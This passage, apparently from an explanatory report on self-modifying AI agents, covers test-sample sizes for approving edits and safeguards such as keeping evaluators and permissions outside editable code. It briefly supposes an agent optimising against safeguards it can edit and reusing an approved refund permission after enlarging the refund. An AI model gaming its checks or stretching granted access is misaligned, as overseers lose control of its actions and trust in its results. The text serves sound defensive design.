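$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidate changes per round, $T$ is the number of rounds, $m$ is the number of new tasks in each round and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of ever approving a change that makes the agent worse on average.

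Suppose the shop tests one change a week for a year and accepts a 5% chance of such a mistake. It would need about 5,600 new tasks every week to bring the margin down to 5 points, or about 1,400 for a margin of 10 points. The formula is conservative, and other methods may need fewer tasks, but few businesses could write even a tenth as many. A better average also doesn't guarantee that the agent improved at every kind of task. It could fix more bugs and still become worse at protecting customer records, so safety tests need a separate score.

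Restricting what the system can edit avoids some of this testing, because the most important parts stay fixed. Lin and colleagues argue that a safeguard inside the editable code becomes something the system can optimise, like any other component. The evaluator, the log and the permission system therefore belong outside that code. A written instruction is a much weaker limit, as the mixed results of safety reminders showed.

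Requiring separate permission for new powers seems most useful against severe harm, because it can work even when a reviewer misses a bad edit. Wei and colleagues recommend independent safeguards for what an agent learns, what it can access and which consequential actions it may take. The shop's agent could then write any refund script, but the payment system would reject the script's requests until a person granted access.

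An agent can use an old permission in a new way. If a shop approves access for a script that refunds $5, that access would still work after the agent edited the script to refund $5,000. The shop could tie each permission to a spending limit and to one version of the script, so that any edit cancels the access until someone approves it again.
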